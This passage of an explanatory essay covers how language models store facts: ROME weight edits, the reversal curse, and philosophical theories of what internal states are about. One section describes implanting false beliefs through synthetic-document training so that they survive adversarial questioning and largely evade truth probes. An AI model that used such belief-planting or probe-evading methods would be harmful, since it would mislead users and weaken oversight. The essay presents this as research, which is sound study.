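Each layer of a transformer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. At the last token of the name, restoring a feed-forward block's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work as a lookup table, taking in a vector that identifies the subject and producing information about that subject. Attention in later layers would then copy this information to the end of the sentence.

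### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If the proposal is right, changing one of these blocks should change the stored fact. The project website for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives the example of editing GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in the block as the table. Multiplying W by a key vector k produces a value vector v.

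1. To find the key, the researchers run the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the activations inside the block at the last token. The average is k\*.
2. To find the value, they search for an output vector v\* that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
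3. They replace W with a new matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, so the block outputs the new value for the tower's key. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, a measure of how much k overlaps with k\*. The edit therefore mainly affects words that produce keys similar to k\*.

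Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for practically all of the edited sentences and for 96.4% of paraphrases. An edit should also leave facts about similar subjects unchanged, so that the Louvre, for example, stays in Paris. For these subjects, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training on the new sentence affected similar subjects much more. In GPT-J, it made the new answer more probable than the old one for every edited sentence, but also for nearly 90% of similar subjects.

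Editing one fact also changed some of the model's statements about related facts. After the researchers changed Liberty Island's stored location to Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. Some of its output was fabricated. When they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was in the block. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the region they had identified by tracing, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that tracing results predict the success of edits only very weakly. An edit can work by adding information that outweighs the old association, wherever that association is stored.

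### What the edits leave unchanged

Edits of this kind work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits, although for a person the two sentences state the same belief.

The high score on paraphrases is weaker evidence than it looks because every paraphrase uses the same name as the edited sentence. The researchers made the paraphrases by putting that name into different templates, so none of them replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "la tour Eiffel" or "the Iron Lady". According to the formula, the edit carries over to those names only if the model computes a similar key from them. It may do so for some names and languages and not for others, but the paraphrase score doesn't measure this.

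Editing methods also handle a fact's consequences poorly. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer method, AlphaEdit, on false facts, such as that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F (it is actually 350°F). If a model took this to be true, it should use 450°F when writing software for an oven and expect bakeries to need stricter safety rules. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect or consequence of a fact without changing the others to match.

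### The reversal curse

The same one-way pattern appears in facts that nobody has edited. Berglund and colleagues named it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named correctly, it could name their celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

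Web pages mention Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, which might explain the gap. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Models trained only on sentences that put the name first almost never gave the name when asked who directed the film. But models can usually answer such questions when the sentence is in the prompt, so they struggle specifically to use what is stored in their weights.

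A fair test of whether a model trained on a fact also learns its reverse needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as *parent of* and *child of*. The usual summary is that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this is misleading, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, "Fido is a dog" doesn't imply "a dog is Fido".

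One explanation for reversal failures is the order in which names appear in the training text. A model that has always seen the director before the film has been trained only to predict the film from the director. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled training data. When the data contained facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly equal. The study also rules out, at least for its own models, the explanation that they haven't learned what an inverse relation is.

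### Reversal as a failure of binding

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, show that left-to-right training is not enough to cause the reversal curse. They trained standard transformers on invented facts in which each person had a unique symbol. The training data gave facts about some people in both directions, so the networks could learn the general rule, and facts about other people in only one. Tested on the missing direction, the networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and ½ is the average if it always ranked second. When Wang and Sun replaced the symbols with two-part names, like a first name and a surname, with each part shared by ten people, standard transformers scored 0%.

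They attribute the difference to two failures of binding. In the experiments with binding IDs, a model had to link two words in one text, but here it has to link separate mentions of the same person. When "Tom Smith" is the subject of a sentence, the network's lower layers compute a vector for him from his name. When "Tom Smith" is the answer, its upper layers produce another vector, which the network uses to predict his name. Nothing in ordinary training makes the two vectors match, so what the network learns about Tom in one role may be unavailable in the other.

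The second failure concerns similar names. Suppose the network computes vectors a and b for two people from activations α and β. If L is the training error and η the step size, one step of training changes a by:

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction for a. The second is the correction for b, which also affects a in proportion to αᵀβ, the overlap between the two sets of activations. A new fact about Tom Smith can therefore disturb what the network has stored about Tom Stone.

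Wang and Sun built a network that predicts the vector for the next concept instead of the words of its name. It answered many of the reversed questions but did worse when more people shared names. Adding a layer that in effect gives each distinct name its own record improved its performance considerably. They acknowledge that this layer would get in the way when two names refer to the same thing. For example, it would give Hesperus and Phosphorus separate records. They also had to decide in advance where the network should store its concepts, so their design reduces the reversal curse in a special case and doesn't show how a general-purpose model could form one record per object.

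A model can also get better at reversal without forming such a record. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised the success rate of a model with a billion weights from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words in sentences and trained models to restore them. BERT then answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly, and a version of Gemma 3 answered 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so the models needed practice at producing the name itself.

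Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared a model's activations when it completes a fact forwards and backwards, and found that they remained far apart. They also used a linear classifier to distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. In Gemma, the classifier failed to separate a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact, and in BERT it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. The researchers take this as evidence that the models store two entries. The activations should differ somewhat, since one state has to lead to the film and the other to the director, but if both drew on one record, one would expect the classifier to find a closer connection. However, the models were small, and the test would miss a connection that isn't linear.

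### How far recent models still show it

The gap is narrower in recent models, but it hasn't closed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage up to the missing word, to see whether it had stored the fact. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply the word for 95–98% of facts. For the facts GPT-5 had stored by this test, it correctly answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% of reversed ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from nine points to two.

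These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 33%, because the facts are different. They also don't show that GPT-5 reversed anything, since its training data probably contained many of the facts in both orders.

In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine models did better on the reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model with a one-way association could also do well on this test. If "Oasis" is an option for which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model can go from Oasis to the club, the order in which it learned the fact. Reasoning may help in the same way, since a model can list some bands and check each one.

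### Implanting false facts with documents

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether any method could make a false fact behave like one that a model had learned in ordinary training. They compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B:

- Prompting: they had another model write 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and used the most effective one.
- Editing: they broke the false story into single claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit.
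- Synthetic documents: they had a model write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other texts that treat the fact as true. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They tested 24 false facts for what they call belief depth. The first tests measured generality, using tasks such as the oven software and rough estimates of quantities that the fact would affect. Models with prompted facts and models trained on documents both did well, except on the most absurd facts. The next tests put the models under pressure. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had another model argue with it over four turns. Models tended to abandon prompted and edited facts, but kept most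 facts learned from documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a combination, using documents to train a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than a plain prompt, but models still abandoned these facts more easily in conversation than facts they had been trained on directly.

Finally, Slocum and colleagues looked at activations. Standard probes for truth classified most facts from both prompts and documents as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, was much harder to fool. The outcome for facts from documents depended on how plausible they were:

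| Kind of false fact | Example | Under pressure | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No |
| Event before that date | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
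| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Belief in the false cake temperature was much more stable. In a version of Qwen 3 trained on the documents, longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues point out that detection by the stricter probe doesn't prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents contain unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe may have responded to those words.

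These results show that a false fact can affect much of a model's behaviour, but they don't show that the model stores the fact in a single record. The documents repeat the fact in thousands of wordings, and the descriptions they are based on include some of its implications, so a model could pass many of the tests by learning many separate associations. The variety of the documents was also one of the main reasons the method generalized so well. This would be expected if a model has to learn each association separately, but variety might equally help it form a single record.

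### One object or several names

People can also have two records for one thing, as early astronomers did for Venus. But someone who learns that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans can apply what she hears about one to the other. McCarthy's programs could do this too, once given a formula stating that two concepts denote the same object. A language model may produce the sentence "George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans" on request and still answer questions about the two names differently, if that sentence is only another association in its weights.

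To show that a model stores a single record about an object, researchers would have to show that a fact learned in one form transfers to others. They would teach the model a new fact under one name and in one direction, keep every other version out of the training data, and then ask about it under another name, in another language and in reverse. They would also look for an internal state that recurs whichever name the text uses and whether the object is the subject or the answer. Changing that state should then change all the answers about the object together, without affecting answers about similar objects.

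Existing experiments meet these conditions only in part. ROME changes answers across many wordings and leaves answers about most similar subjects unchanged, but Meng and colleagues showed this for one name and one direction at a time. Wang and Sun's first networks transferred facts to the reverse direction, but they started with exactly one symbol per person, so they didn't have to learn to recognize the same person twice. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes read the same facts from Spanish as from English, but those facts were in the text the model was processing. A shared code for reading two languages doesn't guarantee that a model can use in English what it learned from French documents.

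Another sign of a connected record would be that facts about one thing support each other. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy on them to 33.8%. In their main experiments, they ranked such questions by how well the model answered related ones. When other speakers gave or hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy dropped 17.6 points for the top 35% and 28.8 points for the bottom 35%. The difference could mean that some facts belong to a connected body of information while others stand alone. It could also mean that the training data covered some subjects more thoroughly, which would strengthen each association separately.

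A more direct test would be to train a model on thousands of documents that give Mary Ann Evans a false birthplace and never mention George Eliot, then ask it where George Eliot was born. The model would have to answer without reasoning first, because otherwise it could recall that the two are the same person and combine two separate facts. If it gave the false birthplace, and also named George Eliot when asked which novelist was born there, that would be good evidence that what it had learned was tied to the novelist and not just to one of her names.

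## What makes an internal state about one thing and not another

Even if a language model had one record for both "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans", something would still have to make that record about a Victorian novelist. The names can't do this on their own, since a database will produce the same inferences if a programmer replaces "key" with "G47" everywhere. Philosophers have developed several accounts of what connects an internal state to a thing in the world. Most of these accounts were designed with animals in mind, but some philosophers now apply them to neural networks.

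### The symbol grounding problem

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with Chinese characters and a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who reads no Chinese, looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back other shapes, which are good answers to the questions. He argued that a computer running a program understands no more than he would, because its rules also depend only on the shapes of symbols. In his view, adding a camera wouldn't help, since it would only deliver more symbols.

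In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer that only manipulates symbols to someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters, so the learner never reaches the things they stand for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*.

A designer's interpretation doesn't solve the problem, because the program runs the same way whatever the designer takes its symbols to mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call a meaning *extrinsic* if it depends on an outside interpreter and *intrinsic* if the state has it regardless of how anyone interprets the state. They raise the same problem for neural networks, which combine vectors by arithmetic instead of matching symbols by their shapes. The vectors are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols, because training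 gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. But a vector's similarity to other vectors doesn't connect it to anything outside the network.

In a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two people stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be discovered when somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they assume an octopus that is never discovered. Most readers will still feel that its messages aren't about coconuts. Whether they are right depends on what makes a state about something.

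### A frog, a fly and a bee

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Such an object is usually a fly, and the frog snaps at it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use such a frog to test theories of content. In their example, a bee sometimes sets off the same internal state as a fly, and the frog snaps at it. The frog has made a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it means "fly or bee".

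In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to explain content by *information*. He held that a signal carries the information that something is the case only if, given the signal, the probability that it is the case is 1. Bees also set off the frog's state, so the state doesn't make a fly certain and carries at most the information that there is a fly or a bee. Anything else that could set it off would have to be included too. The state could then never be wrong, which is a serious defect because a state that cannot be wrong is just an effect of its causes, like a tree's rings.

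Dretske responded that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher or the environment corrects it, and can be wrong afterwards. Jerry Fodor objected that a bee would also have set off the state during the learning period if one had come along. So even then, the state did not carry information about flies in particular.

Fodor's own theory holds that a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend. A horse on a dark night may make someone think "cow", but only because cows make people think "cow". Cows would still cause the thought even if no one ever mistook a horse for one. Fodor concluded that the thought is about cows and that the horse causes an error. The theory gives a less welcome result for the frog. Flies set off the frog's state only because they are small, dark and moving, and bees do so for the same reason. The theory therefore implies that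 the state is about small, dark, moving things, and that a frog that snaps at a bee has represented it correctly.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained what a state is about by its function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. Millikan looked at how the rest of the animal uses the state. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought them food, so for her the state that makes a frog snap means something like "frog food here". Neander looked at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to, which is a small, dark, moving thing. If a frog snaps at a bee that doesn't nourish it, its state is mistaken on Millikan's view but not on Neander's. Neander's view does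 count the state as mistaken if a flaw in the frog's nerves sets it off when nothing is there.

Ned Block and other defenders of *conceptual role* held that a state's meaning depends on what leads to it and what it leads to, in reasoning, perception and action. This works well for "and", since anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers both A and B from "A and B", has grasped what the word means. The frog's state has hardly any role in reasoning, only a link from a visual stimulus to a movement of the tongue. Since bees also trigger the state, its role alone gives no reason to call the frog's response to a bee a mistake. The theory also shares a drawback with Maida and Shapiro's networks, in which each new fact changes the meaning of many old nodes. Millière and Buckner report that Block was unsure whether a state's role is its content or only one of the things that determine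 its content.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows that some states get their content from *structural correspondence*. Relations between places on a map match relations between places in a city, and something similar is true of certain cells in a rat's brain. But the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can be arranged to match a given structure. Shea therefore requires that the animal exploit the correspondence, so that its success depends on the match. The frog's state is too simple to match much, but the frog also needs to know where to strike, and the surface of its visual brain is laid out like a map of what it sees. When Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees in the 1940s, the frogs struck in the wrong direction because they were still using the map after it had stopped matching their surroundings.

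| Theory | What the frog's state is about | Is snapping at a bee a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Dretske, without a learning period) | A fly, a bee or anything else that sets it off | No |
| Causal dependence (Fodor) | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Function, judged by use (Millikan) | Frog food | Yes, if the bee isn't food |
| Function, judged by detection (Neander) | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
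| Conceptual role (Block) | Not settled by the role alone | Not settled |

The table leaves out Shea because his theory uses information and function as well as structural correspondence, which matters mainly for where the frog strikes. Further experiments on frogs would not settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander, because nearly everything small, dark and moving in the ancestral pond was food. The same history therefore fits both "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" as descriptions of what the frog's state is about.

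### Three conditions for networks

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned the common ground of these theories into conditions that researchers can test in a neural network. An activation pattern represents a feature if it meets all three:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the feature.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can be wrong about the feature, and the network then goes wrong in a corresponding way.

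Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to show how to test the conditions. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", although "cabinet" is singular. A probe can show whether the activations carry the information that the subject is plural. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers remove it and see whether the model starts producing the wrong verb forms.

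To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with an error the model actually made, such as continuing with "is" after a plural subject. If the probe reads the subject as singular, they change the activations so that the probe reads it as plural, leaving other information alone. If the model then produces "are", the wrong verb probably came from misrepresenting the subject as singular rather than from a later fault.

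Such a test shows that the state took an unusual value, which caused an unusual output. To call the state *wrong*, we also need a reason to think it is supposed to track the subject's number. Millière and Buckner find this reason in training, which adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions and so favours states that track grammatical number.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has been important in this debate because its states seem to track something that, unlike grammatical number, isn't linguistic. Othello is a two-player board game with 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of moves, many from games a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network received only the names of the squares in the order of play, without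 the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

For each square, the researchers trained a probe to tell from the activations whether it was empty, black or white. The best probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes did much worse. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe works well if it distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. The network recorded the board in different categories from the ones the researchers had first tried.

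Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe read one disc as having the other colour. They checked the network's predicted moves against the altered board and found an average of 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for arrangements of discs that no legal game can produce. These arrangements can't have appeared in training, so the network must have worked out the moves from the altered record rather than recalled them from a similar game.

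Othello-GPT therefore meets the conditions of information and use, and it can plausibly misrepresent the board as well. Tracking the discs is a good way to predict legal moves, so training would favour states that do it. A state that records a white disc as black would then be failing at its function. The published interventions turn correct records into incorrect ones. To complete the case, researchers would take a position where the network predicts an illegal move, check whether its record of the board is wrong there, and see whether correcting the record corrects the prediction.

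According to Millière and Buckner, later work suggests that the network computes the board by adding up the results of many local rules, which sometimes conflict, rather than by using one compact procedure. Researchers have called this a "bag of heuristics". One rule might be that if a certain square has just been played and its neighbour is occupied, the neighbour has probably changed colour.

This counts against the idea that Othello-GPT has a single model of the game that always respects the rules. It counts much less against the claim that a state represents one square as black, because Harding's conditions don't require the network to arrive at the state elegantly. The local rules may even explain the network's errors, if it gets a disc wrong where the rules conflict. Millière and Buckner note that nobody has found the network planning, which would mean using its record to play out several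 future moves and compare the results.

The experiments also do not settle which squares the states are about. Othello's opening position looks the same when rotated 180 degrees, so someone could read "A1" as the name of the square in the opposite corner, H8, and reinterpret every other label the same way. Each list of moves would still describe a legal game, and every probe and intervention would work equally well. Nothing in the network's structure favours either reading, so if a state is about A1 and not H8, this is because people use the label "A1" for that square.

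### From text to the world

Language models learn from descriptions of cities, diseases and people, and not just from lists of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of their states are about these things. The published version of their argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), combines a condition about information with one about history. With the steps written out, it runs roughly as follows:

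1. An internal state is about something in the world, whatever anyone takes it to mean, if it carries causal information about that thing and a process of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.
2. People write in response to the world, so the states of a network that learns from their writing carry causal information about the world.
3. Developers train chatbots further for factual accuracy. This training preserves states that help a chatbot give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.
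4. So some internal states of these chatbots are about things in the world.

Most of the disagreement concerns the first three steps.

#### The conditions

Many simple machines meet the conditions in step 1, so if those conditions are enough, the machines' internal states are about things too. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that the controller represents something, as Chalmers does for a thermostat. They claim only that a state can be about the world, and say that this doesn't give a model understanding, a mind or any idea of what truth is. Another commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, rejected the whole approach because he thinks that no causal relation, however complex, amounts to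 meaning. If he is right, the defenders of every theory in the table need to explain how brain states can have meaning.

#### Information that arrives through other people

The causal chain from a coconut to a language model passes through people who have seen coconuts and written about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that many human thoughts depend on similar chains. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they have heard or read about it. They admit a large difference between humans and text-only models, which depend on people for all their causal links to the world.

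Harnad (2023) considers this difference decisive. In his reply, *Vector Grounding?*, he again compares text to a dictionary. A person can learn most words from other words, and an analysis of dictionaries suggests that about 1,000 would be enough to define all the rest. But the person must learn those 1,000 by recognizing and handling the things they name. Blind people can learn a lot about colours from sighted people because they already connect many other words with their own experience. A chatbot has no such words to start from. Harnad thinks an independent robot that could recognize and manipulate things in the world would have a chance of meaning what it says.

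The two sides disagree about who needs direct contact with the thing a word refers to. Harnad says the system using the word does, because he is asking what words mean *to* that system. Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that the chain reach the thing eventually, as it does through the people who wrote the text. They defend this by describing a future implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings would connect the word "apple" with sights, tastes and movements. But, like a model trained only on text, it would never have been near an apple, and something would still have to make its sensory vectors about apples. The example shows that sensory data isn't sufficient, but it doesn't refute Harnad's claim that the system itself needs direct contact.

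Correlation also leaves open which link in the causal chain a state is about. A state that correlates with Paris also correlates with the word "Paris" and with what people believe about the city. The frog's state could likewise be about the fly or about a pattern of light on the retina, since it correlates with both. The history of selection has to determine which one the state is about.

#### What training selects for

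A language model's basic training rewards it for predicting the next token. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that this goal seems unsuitable for giving a model's internal states a function that involves the world. A prediction succeeds when it matches the text, even if the text is false. If a page says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model does better by predicting "Sydney" than "Canberra".

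Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Tracking something else may be the best way to predict them, as tracking the board was for Othello-GPT. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction a *proximate* function and allow that it can give rise to an *ultimate* one, such as keeping track of a game. They suggest this tentatively and consider it plausible only in limited domains.

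Outside games, there is evidence that models' states mirror parts of the world. Researchers could predict the coordinates of cities from the vectors of several language models better than by chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. After seeing the numerical codes for some colour words, GPT-3 did well at giving the codes for other colours. Iwan Williams argued in 2025 that such a correspondence can give a state content only if it explains the system's success at a task. An accurate map of cities, for example, explains a traveller's success at reaching Lyon. But a model that works only with text seems to have only textual tasks, such as predicting the text of a page about Lyon, and it may succeed at these just by tracking what people write. Williams doesn't claim that this difficulty is insurmountable, but overcoming it would require showing that a model has tasks at which success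 depends on the world, and that it succeeds at them because its states match the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think further training provides such tasks. In one common method, the model gives several answers to a question, and people rank them by standards that include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the developers use its predictions to adjust the model. This training doesn't have to make the model accurate for its states to represent things in the world. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a missed attack is worse for them than a false alarm, but their internal states still represent predators.

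The weak point is that people rank an answer highly when they *believe* it is true, so the method rewards any misconception the raters share. Training could then be selecting for true answers or for answers that look true to raters, much as evolution could have selected the frog's state for detecting food or for detecting small, dark, moving things. Raters are instructed to favor true answers, which supports the first reading if a designer's intentions help determine a function. But then the states' meaning depends partly on the designers, and the argument was supposed to show that the states have meaning on their own. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

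Another doubt is that further training for accuracy may only preserve a state that basic training has already produced, such as one that carries information about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat preservation as enough to give the state its function, and biology offers some support. Feathers probably evolved before birds could fly, but flight is now one of their functions because it helped to preserve them. However, the argument works only if the further training affects that particular state. A few thousand rankings might improve how a model answers without affecting whether it keeps its record of Paris.

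#### Cameras and robot bodies

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a system doesn't need a camera or a body for its states to be about the world, and having one isn't enough to make them so. In the first version of their paper, they applied the account to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and concluded that its states don't refer to things in the world because its training has no standard of success that involves the world. This seems too strict, because if training to predict moves can select for states that track a board, it isn't clear why training to match captions couldn't select for states that track dogs. They also considered a robot whose language model turns requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps. The robot's successes and failures played no part in training the language model, so on their view the body contributed nothing to what the model's states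 are about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary discusses newer robotic systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and recorded movements together. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot produce a physical result. Raters' beliefs matter much less here, since a robot arm that closes beside the cup has failed even if a rater thinks it succeeded. Such a robot would also come closer to meeting Harnad's requirement.

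Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts. Othello-GPT is a mild example, since it recorded whose each disc was rather than its colour. A language model could track something useful for prediction that no human word describes. A probe for a familiar concept might then find a state whose content overlaps with that concept but differs from it.

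### Twin Earth

Information and selection are relations to things outside the system, so a theory that bases content on them is a form of externalism. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The story is set in 1750, when nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his exact double lives on Twin Earth.

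1. Oscar and his double are the same inside (ignoring the water in their bodies).
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and his double's refers to XYZ.
3. So what is inside a speaker does not determine what the speaker's words refer to.

Putnam's argument was about words, but others, including Tyler Burge, extended it to beliefs. If someone secretly brings a glass of XYZ to Earth and Oscar believes it contains water, he is mistaken. His double on Twin Earth would be right about an identical glass.

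One can resist the second premise. Perhaps "water" in 1750 covered any clear drinkable liquid that fills lakes, just as "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. This reply is less convincing for individuals. Twin Earth has its own George Eliot, who wrote the same novels. A reader on Earth who admires George Eliot has never heard of the other one, so it would be strange to say that he admires both.

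The argument applies to neural networks with few changes. Suppose engineers train one network on everything written on Earth up to 1750 and another on everything written on Twin Earth up to the same year. The texts are identical, so if the two networks start from the same random numbers, they end up with the same weights. Every probe then gives the same reading in both, and every intervention has the same effect. But the first network's text came from people who drank H₂O, while the second's came from people who drank XYZ. On the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, the networks' states for "water" are therefore about different liquids, and a researcher could not tell from the weights and activations alone which liquid each state is about.

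If someone takes a copy of Earth's network to Twin Earth, its states are still about H₂O on a theory based on selection, because it got its functions on Earth. More training on Twin Earth might gradually change this. A random number generator could also happen to produce the weights of a third network that answers every question as the other two do. On this theory, its states would not be about anything, because it has no history of selection. Donald Davidson described a human version in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact double of him. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that the double would have no thoughts, and they see this as a reason to doubt that history matters so much.

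### Including the environment, or leaving it out

Twin Earth is a problem for the idea that researchers could read a system's beliefs from its mechanisms. Chalmers compares this project with one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1974, in which someone knows every fact about a man named Karl as a physical system and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. (Davidson's version starts from behaviour alone, which fits the view that a system's beliefs are those that make best sense of what it does.) If Putnam is right, the facts about Karl's body are not enough to settle what he believes, since his double on Twin Earth has the same kind of body and different beliefs.

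One of Chalmers's replies is to let the interpreter use facts about the system's surroundings and history as well as its insides. Researchers already do this. When Meng and colleagues edited what a model had stored about the Eiffel Tower, everyone took the record to be about the tower in Paris, not one on another planet, because they knew where the training text came from. The real difficulties come from more ordinary confusions. If a model has mixed up the biographies of two people named Tom Smith, its record raises the same problem as the robot's record of the two swapped cans, even for a researcher who knows where every sentence came from.

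His other reply is to settle for *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system. Oscar and his double both think of water as something like the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around here. This shared content, together with the planet each lives on, determines that Oscar's thought is about H₂O and his double's is about XYZ, much as the sentence "I'm hungry" is about a different person depending on who says it. Narrow content is often enough to predict behaviour, since both men will reach for the glass when they are thirsty, but it doesn't determine whether their beliefs are true.

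Narrow content is easier to describe for a robot than for a language model that only handles text. The robot's state for a key can be linked to what its camera would register and what its gripper would do, so the robot itself supplies some of the content of "the small metal thing in front of me". In the text-only model, the state for "water" is linked to states for "lake", "drink" and "clear", which are linked to further words. If the model's narrow content is only this pattern of links, Newman's point applies, and far too many things in the world could fit the pattern. A more informative description would be "whatever the people who wrote this text call water", but then the model's states are about water only through those people's use of the word.

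## Whether the words of a language model refer

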